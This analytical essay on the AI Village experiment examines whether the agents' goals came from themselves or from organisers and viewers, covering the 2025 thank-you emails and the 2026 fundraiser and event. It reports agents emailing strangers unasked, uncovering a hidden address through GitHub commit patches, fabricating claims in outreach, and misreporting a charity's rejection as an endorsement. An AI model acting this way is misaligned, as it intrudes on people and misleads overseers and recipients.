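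Conduct of this kind is better evidence about an agent than going along with a suggestion. Suppose that an agent with a taste for clearing its inbox would do so in 95 of every 100 weeks in which somebody suggested it, and that an agent without the taste would do so in 80, just to be helpful. Suppose also that an agent with a habit of documenting bugs would break a ban on it in 30 weeks out of 100, and an agent without the habit in 2. These numbers are invented, but they show how much each observation should change our minds about whether the agent has the tendency:

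Clearing the inbox after a suggestion: 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2

Documenting bugs despite a ban: 0.30 / 0.02 = 15

The first observation barely changes the odds, and the second multiplies them by 15. When an agent does what somebody asked it not to do, something other than the request must be causing the behaviour.

That something could be the agent's memory rather than the model, however. In August the organisers still usually announced a goal only once, so a note in o3's memory about an unfinished search could easily outweigh the goal. Tekofsky raises the same doubt about Gemini 2.5 Pro and asks whether a fresh instance would develop the same pattern.

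Newcomers offer a partial answer, since they have no notes of their own. GPT-5 joined the Village on 18 August 2025, the first day of the games contest, and within an hour it was making a spreadsheet to keep score, which its memory cannot explain. Tekofsky writes that GPT-5 and o3 both neglected goals for weeks in favour of spreadsheets. This suggests a cause that the two OpenAI models share, though the later GPT-5.2 has not behaved this way. The contest may also explain GPT-5's spreadsheet, since a scoreboard is a reasonable thing to want in one. So may the tools, which were the same for every agent. Binksmith had already suspected that the Google accounts encouraged agents to write documents.

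Gemini 3 Pro, which joined in late 2025, also mistook its own errors for faults in the system. It had a separate memory, but it shared a chat with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Tekofsky reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints made other agents doubt their computers. Binksmith writes that Gemini agents kept making mistakes, so the organisers' instructions give them an extra reminder to look up a button's position before clicking on it. Misclicks and memory probably both contribute, since a model that misclicks more often has more failures to record in its memory.

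A comparison from February 2026 points more strongly to memory and circumstances. The Village then had two agents running Claude Opus 4.5, one in a different scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Binksmith says the team noticed no major difference in competence between them over four months. In the free week, one contributed more than 20 historical documents to the Time Capsule, while the other worked with Mark Carrigan, a researcher at the University of Manchester, on an article calling for more experiments like the Village. The second agent had built up a readership on the newsletter platform Substack during an earlier goal, so it already had an outlet and people to write with. If the same model can choose so differently, one agent's choice is weak evidence of what the model prefers. However, the different scaffolds may also have affected their choices, and the comparison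 covers only one week.

As with GPT-4o's pauses, a habit can come from the model itself without reflecting a preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have documented bugs because it believed its computer was broken. In June 2026 it called the other agents' pursuit of finished games "a dangerous distraction" from mapping the environment, a sensible view if the environment were hostile. Its persistence is good evidence of a recurring mistaken belief, but we would need other evidence to say that it liked the work.

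### How much the organisers intervened

In June 2026 Binksmith wrote that the organisers intervene very rarely. In a typical 20-hour week they send the kickoff message and "maybe 1-4 steering messages". He says they send these to pause the Village for a technical repair, to clear up a reasonable confusion about the software (for instance, when the organisers forgot to explain something), and sometimes to bring back agents that have strayed far from the goal, though they often leave such agents alone to see what happens.

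The goal pages broadly support the rate for 2026. They show one steering message in the April week and at least three in the June week, when the agents were spread over two chat rooms with different goals. These are minimum counts, because the model-written narratives include only some messages. October 2025 probably had more steering. In 15 hours of running time, Binksmith repeatedly told the agents to stop waiting. Zak Miller explained that human helpers could not do computer tasks, and later helped Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a script.

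Binksmith says readers can see the organisers' messages in the chat, but the organisers also helped the agents elsewhere. In February 2026 the agents believed that only administrators could publish websites from their GitHub projects. Binksmith corrected this in a comment on GitHub, and Claude Opus 4.6 put the handbook online within minutes. The agents had already chosen and written the handbook before he helped them publish it.

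His estimate seems to leave out automated messages, which are another form of steering. Kozobarich reports that the organisers added a nudge for idle agents after Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept stopping early, and Gemini 3.5 Flash received six nudges in the June week alone. Binksmith switched the nudges off that August, after more than 40 had been sent in error, often to agents that were waiting on purpose.

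The number of messages is also a poor measure of their influence. In April 2026 Binksmith asked each agent to build an online world "according to your own vision" and not to be swayed by the others. A day later he observed that most of the worlds were "fairly ordinary websites" and said the organisers had imagined expansive spaces, perhaps in two or three dimensions. Within hours every agent had switched to maps and scenes that visitors could move around in. This one message, well within the stated rate, determined what all the worlds had in common. It fits the third reason only loosely, since the kickoff message had asked for a webpage and not mentioned dimensions.

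From July to November 2026 the organisers stopped letting the agents choose their own goals and assigned each one a separate goal in its prompt. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) shows that staff intervened many times in this period, sometimes to stop conduct they disapproved of, such as merchandise mocking a named academic. On 3 November Tekofsky told Gemini 3.1 Pro that its Twitter messages had become repetitive and that it might be distressed, and offered it a week off from posting. The agent agreed, then spent the rest of the day publishing hundreds of chapters of a thesis called "Architecture of Friction".

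A change of task in late July had a much larger effect. A person named George, described later in the narrative as an admin, moved Claude Opus 5 from word puzzles to mathematics. The agent had seven disproofs by that evening and had disproved about 480 conjectures by 6 November.

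## The December 2025 thank-you emails

The goal for Christmas week in 2025 left the agents nearly as free as they were in weeks when they chose their own goals. The week ended with complaints from several well-known programmers and a public argument about who was to blame.

On 22 December Binksmith asked the agents to "do random acts of kindness". AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) includes his full message. He wanted the agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!)" acts as they could for a variety of humans by the end of the week. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it. He recommended that the ten agents pursue many directions in parallel and not cluster on the same attempt. He did not mention email or thanking people, and viewers could no longer write in the chat.

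### From the goal to Rob Pike

According to the narrative on the same page, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, the agents divided the work within minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank people in the AI community, Claude Opus 4.5 would email the maintainers of open-source software, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs on GitHub. Less than an hour and a half later, Claude Opus 4.5 sent its first email, to Denis Pushkarev, who maintains core-js, a widely used JavaScript library. By the end of the day it had sent 11 emails, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent 24.

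Hardly anyone replied, so the agents tallied the emails they could confirm they had sent. Under a procedure they called "Law M", an agent had to see Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then find the email in its Sent folder. This did not show whether the recipient was glad to get the email. GPT-5.2 put "no reply needed" in the subject line of its thanks to The Carpentries, an educational non-profit, although only a reply could have made the email count. Another announcement, from one of the agents, said that it had finished appreciating all nine of its teammates, who were also AI agents.

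By Christmas Day the tally was 157 acts. The narrative doesn't make clear whether this was Claude Haiku 4.5's total or the group's. It mentions one confirmed positive response, a warm reply from Laurie Blake of the chair-caning business Caning Canada, so the count under Binksmith's condition was much closer to 1 than to 157.

On 24 December Claude Opus 4.5 found that adding ".patch" to the web address of a GitHub commit (a recorded change to a program) often reveals the author's email address, even when the author's profile hides it. The next day the agent used this method to find the address of Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8.

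Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, reconstructed the next few minutes in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025). He saved the transcripts that the Village's website loads in the background and had Claude Code search them for Pike's name. At 18:37 UTC the agent reported that it had found the address of "a legendary figure". Its computer session ended before it had written anything else. The next session ended after it wrote the subject line, and the third after it typed the body. It sent the email at 18:43.

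This was its third email of the day. The agent had emailed Anders Hejlsberg of Microsoft at 18:14 and Guido van Rossum, who created Python, at 18:28. It then considered Brendan Eich, Linus Torvalds and Ken Thompson for the fourth. Claude Haiku 4.5 had emailed Eich and Torvalds the day before, so the two agents do not seem to have kept track of whom the other had thanked.

### Who thought of emailing

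The idea of sending the emails very probably came from the agents. Willison's extracts show that Claude Opus 4.5 picked Pike, but they begin when it already has his address, so they don't show who first proposed emailing anyone. According to the narrative, the agents made that decision in the minutes after the kickoff message, and Tekofsky writes that they "decided to send thank-you emails". Neither account mentions a suggestion from outside. Somebody could have emailed the idea to an agent, but there was hardly time to do so.

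Tekofsky also says that the incident happened "without human prompting", which is true of the emails but not of the goal behind them. The agents had to do as many kind things as possible, for many different people, by Friday, and software agents have few ways to do that. By asking for a large number of acts, Binksmith made email attractive without mentioning it. The organisers had set up Gmail accounts for the agents, and Claude Opus 4.5 needed only about a quarter of an hour per email, whereas fixing a bug can take days and might please one person.

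The organisers therefore set the goal and provided most of the means, while the agents chose the sub-project and the recipients and wrote the emails. If the organisers had asked each agent for a single act of kindness, or had not given them email accounts, Pike would probably not have heard from the agents.

The goal did not require the agents to send emails, however. Gemini 3 Pro planned to work on bugs. DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to have offered people something it had built, since Binksmith had to tell it that the thing ran only on its own machine. But at least four agents, from two companies, sent thank-you emails even though Binksmith had asked them to spread out. This suggests that the goal and the accounts made agents more likely to choose email, whichever model they ran on. The four choices were not independent, though, because the agents could read one another's plans in the chat.

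Some of them had also run email campaigns that autumn, first for a goal to reduce global poverty (begun 20 October) and then for a goal to create a popular puzzle game (begun 3 November). Tekofsky reports that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part, and their notes could have made email an obvious choice in December. Tekofsky does not list Claude Opus 4.5 among the senders, so it may not have had such notes.

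In the autumn the agents made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone and strangers were spared the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 acted on much the same idea but caused more annoyance because it was more capable. It looked up a real address and checked that its message had gone out.

### The dispute

Pike posted a screenshot of the email on the social network Bluesky and wrote that he could not remember the last time he was so angry. He was angry with people who spend trillions on equipment, damage society and then "have your vile machines thank me for striving for simpler software", and did not single out the agent or AI Digest. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a similar email to Rich Hickey, the creator of the programming language Clojure. Hickey responded with *Thanks AI!*, a sarcastic letter of thanks to "'AI' purveyors".

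Willison blamed the organisers, AI Digest, for letting agents email strangers without any human review, which he called irresponsible. He found the Village interesting as a test of AI models but objected to its taking up the time of people uninvolved in it. He also criticised the signature, "Claude Opus 4.5", because some commenters had concluded that Anthropic was emailing people. Anthropic had made the model but had no part in running the experiment. The email named the AI Village below the signature and warned that the recipient was dealing with an AI system, but a reader could easily read the sender's name as that of a company's product.

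Binksmith replied on Twitter. Gizmodo called the reply breezy, and Willison added it to his article. Binksmith said that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not really grappled with the problem. He defended the accounts, saying that agents cannot run a shop or organise an event without some way to reach the outside world. He expected the emails to have wasted very little time, but acknowledged that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" and that other people's reactions were worse than the team would have predicted.

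Binksmith is probably right about the time. If 157 people each spent a minute on an email, they lost less than three hours in total. But Pike objected to receiving gratitude from a machine that he associated with an industry he detests, not to losing a minute, so a shorter email would not have helped.

### Who answers for the emails

The dispute treated who came up with the plan and who should answer for it as one question. Willison writes that AI agents can never have "true agency" and that the decision to contact a stranger must remain a human one. The second claim does not depend on the first. Claude Opus 4.5 chose Pike, found the address and wrote the message itself, which is why it is a problem that no person checked any of it.

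The organisers are responsible for the emails because they set the goal, supplied the accounts and could have required a review. They also had a warning in Tekofsky's article about the autumn emails, published on 21 November, a month before the kindness goal. The article was mostly about whether the emails were true, and Willison replied that this missed the point, since even an accurate email can be unwelcome. Binksmith conceded that the team probably should have changed the agents' instructions during the poverty goal.

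Blaming the agent would mostly excuse the people involved, though one could argue that an agent that makes a choice should carry some of the blame. A volunteer who sent hundreds of unwanted letters on a charity's behalf could lose a position or a reputation, and so would have reason to be more careful next time. An agent can write an apology, but nobody can penalise it. Anthropic might reasonably answer for how readily its models send such emails, but not for the decision to let them email strangers.

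The organisers' responsibility for the emails does not mean that they planned or wanted them. Someone studying what agents tend to do should still count the emails as the agents' idea, in response to a goal that rewarded large numbers.

### From complaints to an approval tool

Other recipients complained to the agents directly. Van Rossum wrote only "Stop." Dan Abramov, a programmer known for his work on the web library React, told Claude Opus 4.5 that spamming people is "not actually a 'kindness'". He asked it to tell the whole Village this and confirm that it had.

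According to the narrative, Claude Opus 4.5 found Abramov's complaint at 18:10 on 25 December. The narrative describes van Rossum's complaint immediately afterwards, but the agent emailed him at 18:28, so he could not have complained about that email by 18:10. In the narrative, an agent also says that the two complaints validate "Adam's new policy", which dates from 26 December. The agents therefore probably read at least one of the complaints after Binksmith had told them to stop.

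Binksmith gave Pike's experience and the wider reaction as his reasons for the change, and did not mention the replies in the agents' inboxes. Outsiders seem to have stopped the emails by complaining in public, where the organisers would see it, rather than by persuading the agents.

Complaints to the agents might have worked eventually, since a request to stop is harder to misread than a rejection, but the agents had handled rejections badly before. During the poverty goal, the charity Heifer International turned down their website in separate emails to two agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had "validated" it. Claude Opus 4.1, which had understood the rejection it received, later told other organisations that Heifer was deploying the site globally.

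At 18:00 UTC on 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The organisers put the same instruction in the agents' prompts. The agents dropped their campaigns at once and began preparing contributions to open-source projects. At 18:37 Binksmith ruled those out too by forbidding GitHub comments and pull requests (proposed changes to someone else's code).

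The agents then turned to writing documents, as they often do, and produced a field guide to "consent-centric kindness", with appendices and a decision tree. GPT-5.1 wrote that kindness without the option to say no thanks "is just pressure with a smile". This summarises the recipients' objection well, but the agents had already heard the objection, so we can't infer much about whether they would have thought of it unaided.

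The week's last project came from an outsider, Atlas Goldberg, who had earlier contacted Claude Opus 4.5 for an interview. Goldberg emailed to suggest a platform where people could ask for help, giving the agents a project much as a chat message might have in the spring. The agents built a working web form within hours and asked Binksmith for permission to launch it, but did not receive approval that day.

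Willison first thought that telling agents not to send emails was a weak remedy, since AI Digest could have disabled their accounts. He changed his mind because an agent with a browser can sign up for free webmail elsewhere. As long as the agents have an ordinary computer and internet access, the organisers have to rely partly on the agents to follow instructions.

The approval tool came about three and a half months later. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), with a narrative by Claude Sonnet 4.6, says the tool was introduced on Day 378 of the Village, which works out as 14 April 2026. A bug lost all of that day's requests, and Tekofsky fixed it the next day. At about this time, the agent gemini-3-1-pro wrote in its post *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that several requests were still waiting for review.

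An agent using the tool submits a message and its recipient, and staff approve or deny the request. Binksmith explains that staff look for "substantial value to the human recipient" because the agents often overestimated how much their messages would help people, or did not consider it at all. Replies are exempt, as are messages to AIs outside the Village.

In December Binksmith had also made the recipient's view the test, but the agents were to find it out after the email had arrived, whereas staff now have to judge it beforehand. The thank-you to Pike would almost certainly have failed that test, because it offered him only praise. However, if the December ban was still fully in force, the tool also relaxed it, since agents could now write to a stranger when staff agreed.

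On 5 May 2026, Willison (2026) recalled the Pike email while criticising a different experiment, in which an AI agent had bothered suppliers and the police. He argued that such experiments need human operators in the loop for any outbound action that affects other people. AI Digest had introduced much the same arrangement three weeks earlier. It still depends on the agents' cooperation, because when staff deny a request, the software prompts the agent not to send the message but leaves it with a browser and an email account.

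Before 26 December, the emails showed whom the agents wanted to contact and what they wanted to write. Because of the tool, the messages approved since April 2026 also reflect what staff consider worthwhile. The requests, including those staff turned down, are closer to a record of the agents' own ideas, although an agent may not bother to ask when it expects a refusal.

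## The 2026 fundraiser and event without viewers in the chat

In 2026 the organisers repeated two of the 2025 goals with newer models and no viewers in the group chat. Both results were lower by the most obvious measure. The agents raised $510 for charity, down from $1,984 in 2025, and 15 people came to their event, down from 23.

### The same goal a year later

Binksmith set the fundraising goal on 2 April 2026, exactly a year after the first one. He gave it to only some of the agents, so that the team would resemble the original four. *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), a post on the programmers' site DEV, lists them as Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined near the end. The other agents spent these weeks playing a role-playing game in a separate chat room.

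Binksmith also recommended choosing a charity that was "widely known and recognizable", and the agents chose Doctors Without Borders (MSF). On the Effective Altruism Forum, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) described MSF as a cause the agents had "collectively identified as high-impact", without mentioning the recommendation. The agents picked MSF themselves from among many famous charities, but the 2025 team had chosen Helen Keller International without any such hint, so the organisers influenced the choice more in 2026.

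| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2 April to 9 May | 2 to 24 April |
| Agents at a time | 4 | 4, then 6 for the last few days |
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1, later Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, later Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 |
| Running time | 60 or 66 hours | 68 or 93 hours |
| Supporters | 26 | 17 |
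| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Average per supporter | $76 | $30 |

The running time for 2026 is uncertain. AI Digest lists 93 hours, but the goal covered 17 weekdays, and at the Village's usual four hours a day that makes 68. The lower figure fits better with Tekofsky's statement that the team aimed for a similar number of hours in both years. For 2025, the 66-hour count gave about $7.52 per agent-hour. The same calculation for 2026 gives much less:

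$510 / (4 agents × 93 hours) ≈ $1.37 per agent-hour

Using 68 hours raises the 2026 figure to about $1.88, though counting the two late arrivals would lower it a little. Whichever hours we use, the newer agents brought in between a sixth and a quarter as much per hour.

However, the 2026 agents made far more than the 2025 agents, who had mostly tweeted, posted on forums and sent out a press release. They built a 29-page campaign site, a trivia game about MSF and a memory game about supply logistics. They also published two YouTube videos, wrote guides to employers' donation-matching schemes and composed a poem for donors to unlock at $500. In *New YouTube Video* (2026), gemini-3-1-pro offered free code reviews in exchange for donations. If such output brought in money, the second campaign should have raised much more than the first.

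### How the $510 came in

The appeal, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), was hosted on the donation site Every.org by Claude Opus 4.6's account, claude.opus.46.model. It had a goal of $5,000 and raised $505. The charity's page on the site, *Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF)*, lists 16 supporters for that amount. AI Digest's total is one donor and $5 higher, so somebody probably gave $5 through MSF's own donation system, which the agents had also advertised.

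By 7 April, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) reported $115 from three people. Three days later the total was $235 from six, and Gemini announced that the agents had beaten the previous year's $232. The agents had found that figure on one agent's page and mistaken it for the total of the whole first fundraiser. Binksmith corrected them on 14 April, and *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) gave the real total.

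The mistake would probably not have lasted 12 days if the chat had been open to viewers. The correct figure was on AI Digest's website, and anyone who had followed the first fundraiser could have pointed it out. But the error probably didn't cost the charity much. The agents raised about $300 in the eight working days before the correction, when they thought they were close to a record or past it, and about $210 in the nine working days from then on, when they knew they were far behind.

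The average gift fell more than the number of donors. The 17 donors in 2026 would have given about $1,300 at the 2025 average, and the 26 donors in 2025 would have given $780 at the 2026 average. This comparison is uncertain because one or two generous people can raise the average a lot in a group this small. If a couple of large gifts caused the jump in mid-April 2025, the two fundraisers were otherwise fairly similar.

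### Why the money fell

Tekofsky thinks the main reason is that fewer people, and so fewer likely donors, were excited to follow along. She attributes this partly to the closed chat, because viewers could no longer comment, prod the agents and help them. Another factor was that people were used to agents at work, so a fundraiser run by AIs was less novel. She also notes that the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs.

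These explanations are plausible, but they overlap. A viewer who would have enjoyed teasing the agents in the chat may have stopped watching because the chat was closed, because the joke was a year old, or both. The smaller audience is then partly a result of the other two causes, not a separate cause.

Even if we knew exactly how many people watched, we could not assign fixed dollar shares of the fall in donations to the smaller audience and the faded novelty, because their effects multiply together. Suppose that half as many people followed the Village in 2026, and that each gave half as much because the idea was no longer new. These halves are invented, but together they would reduce $1,984 to $496, which is close to what happened. If we count the smaller audience first, it accounts for $992 of the fall and the faded novelty accounts for $496. If we count the novelty first, the amounts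 swap.

There were only two fundraisers, and almost everything differed between them. Besides the changes Tekofsky lists, the agents had a different charity, a different donation site and a shorter campaign. Some viewers came from the effective altruism movement and may have preferred Helen Keller International, which GiveWell had endorsed, to a charity picked for its fame. A viewer had offered to match donations in 2025, but in 2026 Gemini told readers there was no match.

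The organisers' approval rule also held the agents back. Gemini-3-1-pro explained that it covered even posts on Reddit and the Effective Altruism Forum. The 2025 agents had been free to make their case on any website they could access. Tekofsky does not include the rule among her explanations, but it may well have mattered. It came from complaints about the kindness emails, so the agents may have raised less money partly because they were bothering fewer strangers.

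### Fundraising among AIs

The agents put much of their effort into social networks for AI agents, such as ClawPrint, The Colony and 4claw. Tekofsky describes ClawPrint as a small blogging platform with 37 writers and 187,460 comments, all but 190 of them by Claude Opus. On Twitter, GPT-5.4 had barely ten followers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds there the year before.

Nobody seems to have told the agents to raise money from AIs. Tekofsky suggests that they were continuing from a recent week of talking to agents outside the Village. The approval rule also pushed them in this direction because it exempts messages to outside AIs. An agent that wanted to promote the campaign could post on ClawPrint at once, but had to wait for staff to decide whether it could post on Reddit.

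The rule cannot explain everything, because the agents could also post on DEV and Twitter. Kozobarich argues that the agents treated trust as the main obstacle and put more effort into proving that the fundraiser was genuine than into finding donors. Their motto was "Verify the rails, not the custodians", meaning that donors should check the payment system instead of trusting the agents. They also published the campaign's status in a machine-readable file. This would suit an AI reader, but a person deciding whether to give $20 could just look at the donation page.

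Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the agents were mostly talking to themselves on these platforms, and it noted the threads in its memory to avoid them. Tekofsky reports that when it later rewrote its memory, the practical note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". The agent still avoided the threads, but its original reason was no longer recognisable in the note.

The contacts with AIs were of some use, as at least two of the 17 donors had dealt with the agents before giving, though in both cases a human presumably paid. One entry on the donation page comes from an instance of Claude Opus 4.6 outside the Village and its "principal", the person it works for. They thank the Village for an earlier goal that had let the agents talk to each other. The other donor, AliKelDev, had verified Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

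On 15 April Tekofsky told the agents to think beyond posting links and "apply all your creativity". According to AI Digest's narrative, they then turned from the agent platforms to human readers. In a later article, Tekofsky presents the campaign as a test of "full autonomy". That description is too strong, because she had prompted one of the campaign's main changes of direction herself.

### Minuteandone

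The other person who changed the campaign was a supporter known only as Minuteandone, whom AI Digest's narrative calls the Village's most engaged human supporter. They were in touch with the agents by 10 April, when Gemini thanked "human helper Minuteandone" for this advice: "Tell your human to donate to MSF." The advice suited the agents' chosen audience, because the AIs on ClawPrint have no money but may have owners who do.

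Minuteandone's best-known contribution is the YouTube channel. GPT-5.4 had assumed that it could not create one, and Minuteandone told it that it could. Minuteandone may only have corrected a false belief about a project the agent already wanted, or may also have suggested the project. GPT-5.4's assumption, as reported in the narrative, slightly favours the first reading, because an agent is more likely to have formed a view on something it had considered.

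The game is a clearer case, because Minuteandone suggested that the team build one and the agents built two. It is unclear from the narrative whether they had started either before the suggestion. The agents seem to have chosen the subject and design themselves.

Most of Minuteandone's other messages reported faults. They noticed that links in the video descriptions were cut off, so viewers could not reach the donation page. They also objected to a tool that produced thank-you letters for donors, writing that it "feels kinda like your lying" because the letters were not personal and did not come from the agents. The agents fixed both problems. The second was more than a technical fault, and none of the agents had raised it, although they had spent weeks trying to prove that the campaign was honest.

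These messages almost certainly did not reach the agents through the group chat, which was closed to viewers. The narrative quotes an agent telling its colleagues that "Minuteandone just posted" the complaint about the letters and repeating the text, which the agent would have had little reason to do if everyone could already see it. The word "posted" also suggests a public page more than an email, and Binksmith reports that recent agents often neglect email.

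The most likely channel is GitHub. In *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, gemini-3-1-pro mentions that the agents had opened public discussion pages there to show that the campaign was legitimate. (The 12 in the title is wrong, since only four agents were taking part at the time.) The narrative also identifies AliKelDev by a GitHub username, so supporters did turn up there. But supporters could also have used the agents' live question-and-answer page for donors or the comments under YouTube videos. No published account names the channel. AI Digest's AI Village dataset, which includes the agents' computer sessions with screenshots, would probably show which one it was.

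If the corrections came through GitHub, the agents' obsession with verification had the useful side effect of creating a place where a person could correct them. A message there was easier to miss than one in the chat, since an agent had to open the page and then tell the others. But it was public and came from one recognisable name, so the agents could learn that this person was usually right, which had been harder in the crowded chat of 2025.

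Minuteandone did much of the useful work that viewers had done in the first fundraiser, without their requests for Wordle and cat videos. One attentive person was enough to find broken links and tell an agent what it was able to do. But the 2025 viewers had also been the likely donors, and one person improving a website could not replace them in that role. There is no sign that the channel or the games brought in any particular gift. After Gemini announced a video, with the total at $350, three more people gave a combined $160. One of the campaign's last donors, AliKelDev, already knew the agents from Moltbook.

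### An event with an appointed helper

The organisers supplied the helper for the event themselves. On 8 June 2026 Tekofsky asked four agents, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, to "Organize an event!" The agents could decide everything else as long as humans could attend and the event took place at a venue in San Francisco. The venue requirement ruled out a public park, which had been the solution in 2025.

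Tekofsky gave the agents a week of Larissa Schiavo's time and a $1,000 budget, which Schiavo would spend at their request. Schiavo had hosted the 2025 event as a volunteer. This time she was on call from nine to five and was explicitly allowed to push back on the agents' proposals or suggest alternatives, though Tekofsky added that Schiavo was there to support the agents' aims and not her own.

The agents had a concept before Schiavo greeted them. According to AI Digest's narrative, GPT-5.5 proposed a "Human × AI Field Day", Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a showcase and meetup, and they merged the two. Schiavo then offered them two venues, The Fold, which holds about 150 people, and Vivarium, which holds about 300. The agents unanimously chose The Fold. Schiavo signed the rental agreement, and by mid-afternoon the team had a paid venue and a date, Saturday 13 June.

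| Matter | What the agents decided | What Schiavo or the organisers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | A showcase with activities for guests | It had to be at a San Francisco venue |
| Venue | The Fold, out of two | Schiavo chose the two |
| QR codes on printed material | None at first, then allowed | Schiavo objected to the ban |
| Planning documents | One main plan instead of many | Schiavo asked them to cut the duplicates |
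| A wall showing guests' contributions | Claude Fable 5 built it | Schiavo suggested it |
| Running the evening | Instructions and cues for Schiavo | Schiavo followed them and set at least one of the questions |

The 2026 event does not show that the agents had become better at finding a venue since 2025, because nobody asked them to find one. Schiavo knew the city, could sign a contract and had money to spend, and the agents only had to choose between two options. They had a reason to prefer the smaller room if they expected a modest crowd.

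The QR codes are the best example of Schiavo changing a decision the agents had already made. The team had a policy against putting the codes on printed material, although guests could have used them to open the web pages that several of the planned activities ran on. She pushed back on 10 June, and the agents reversed the policy within the hour. The agents knew from the kickoff message that she was experienced and had the right to object, so although they may have found her argument convincing, they would probably have given way to a weaker one too. The speed of the reversal is therefore good evidence of the authority the organisers had given her, but weak evidence of how firmly the agents held their view.

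She did not direct everything. Nobody seems to have prompted GPT-5.5 to write plans for food and logistics, or Claude Opus 4.8 to notice that the team had the wrong street number for the venue. Claude Fable 5, a new model that joined the team on 9 June, tested the activities before any guest arrived by pretending to be a shy guest called Sam who would not ask for help. It found an activity that a guest could not complete alone and a schedule with outdated times, and the team fixed both that day. In 2025 viewers had found this kind of problem themselves, when they tried to use the broken sign-up form.

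Schiavo also did the physical work. She did the shopping, had the posters printed at a FedEx shop when her own printer broke, and tested the projector, microphones and internet connection at The Fold the day before the event. The event could not have taken place in that form without her, even where the agents had done all the planning.

Viewers had a small part in all this. On 10 June Binksmith gave the agents the ability to run websites with databases, and agents in the other chat room quickly put up a guestbook where anyone could write. The narrative is inconsistent about who used it, first describing an anonymous entry, "wow, a bird", as a visitor's and later counting all of the first 15 entries as the agents' own. But during the event somebody signing as "J." sent greetings from Europe. Promoters also left spam on the wall meant for guests, which an agent had to hide before the event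 opened. The guestbook let the public write to the agents again, though the agents now saw messages only when they checked the web page.

### The evening, and who came

An organiser announced that Claude Fable 5, a member of the team, would not be there because Anthropic had suspended access to the model under a US export control directive. The narrative puts the announcement at midnight, but its clock was almost certainly in universal time, which makes it about 5 p.m. in San Francisco, two hours before the event.

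Schiavo asked the agents to put instructions for running the show at the top of her to-do list, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so. She was then working under the agents' direction, but this did not last because they were too slow for a live audience. Claude Opus 4.8 was rewriting its memory when she gave the first cue and took 69 seconds to respond. Kimi K2.6 missed its turn more than once. During one demonstration, Schiavo called its name, got no answer and suggested improvising, and Claude Opus 4.8 filled in for Kimi.

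The agents could not see the room properly either. When a guest named Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera, Gemini 3.5 Flash identified it as a utility knife, GPT-5.5 as cloth or a strap, and Claude Opus 4.8 as a blank white rectangle. Toshi also complained that the event looked like a "generic AI creativity lab". Claude Opus 4.8 replied that the team had planned cautiously because it could not see the guests and feared failing in front of them. The reply is weak evidence of fear, but the plans were very cautious. That caution seems to have come from the agents, since Schiavo had argued for fewer restrictions, at least on the QR codes.

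Fifteen people attended, out of more than 70 who had signed up. In 2025, only eight people had signed up by two days before the event, but 23 came to the park. One likely reason for the low turnout in 2026 is that many sign-ups came from readers of AI Digest's newsletter, which went out on the first night and mentioned the event. By the next day, 37 people had said they were coming. Some of these readers may have clicked the button just to encourage the agents, and some may have lived far from San Francisco. The event was also no longer the first of its kind, and guests had less than a week's notice.

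Schiavo was an effective replacement for viewers. In one afternoon she gave the agents what viewers had failed to give them with dozens of messages over a month, and nobody diverted the agents to look at cats. But the second event drew fewer people than the one in 2025, even with her help, a proper venue and money to spend. She had known most of the people in the park in 2025. If she spent the whole 2026 budget, it came to about $67 per guest.

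The appointment also meant that the 2026 event didn't test whether the agents could persuade a capable helper to come, which was one of the few things the first event had tested. In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find a host, and it reached Schiavo with a Twitter post that she could have ignored. In 2026 AI Digest arranged for her to be there, so her week of work shows only how well the agents use such a helper.

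## How to test whether a goal came from the agents

In each of these cases we had to guess what the agents would have done if people had behaved differently. Researchers can estimate this by running the same agents many times and changing one influence at a time, such as whether anyone makes a suggestion, how the organisers word the goal, what the agents remember or which other agents are in the chat. The more often a goal recurs across these changes, the more it is the agents' own. A goal that appears only when a viewer proposes it came mostly from the viewer.

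### Comparing runs

To measure the effect of a suggestion, researchers would take the share of runs in which the agents adopt a goal after somebody suggests it, and subtract the share in which they adopt it when nobody does. With P for probability and a vertical bar for "given", this is:

Effect of the suggestion = P(goal | suggestion) − P(goal | no suggestion)

In a hypothetical test, researchers make 40 copies of the group of four agents from May 2025, all with the same memories, and ask each group to pick a goal. In 20 runs, a person proposes an event for 100 people, and 16 of those groups choose one. In the other 20, nobody mentions events, and 3 groups still choose one.

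0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65

The suggestion makes a group 65 percentage points more likely to choose an event, give or take about 23 points with this few runs. The agents still deserve some credit. If the suggestion never deters a group that would otherwise have chosen an event, about 3 of the 16 groups would have chosen one without it, and the other 13 chose one because of it.

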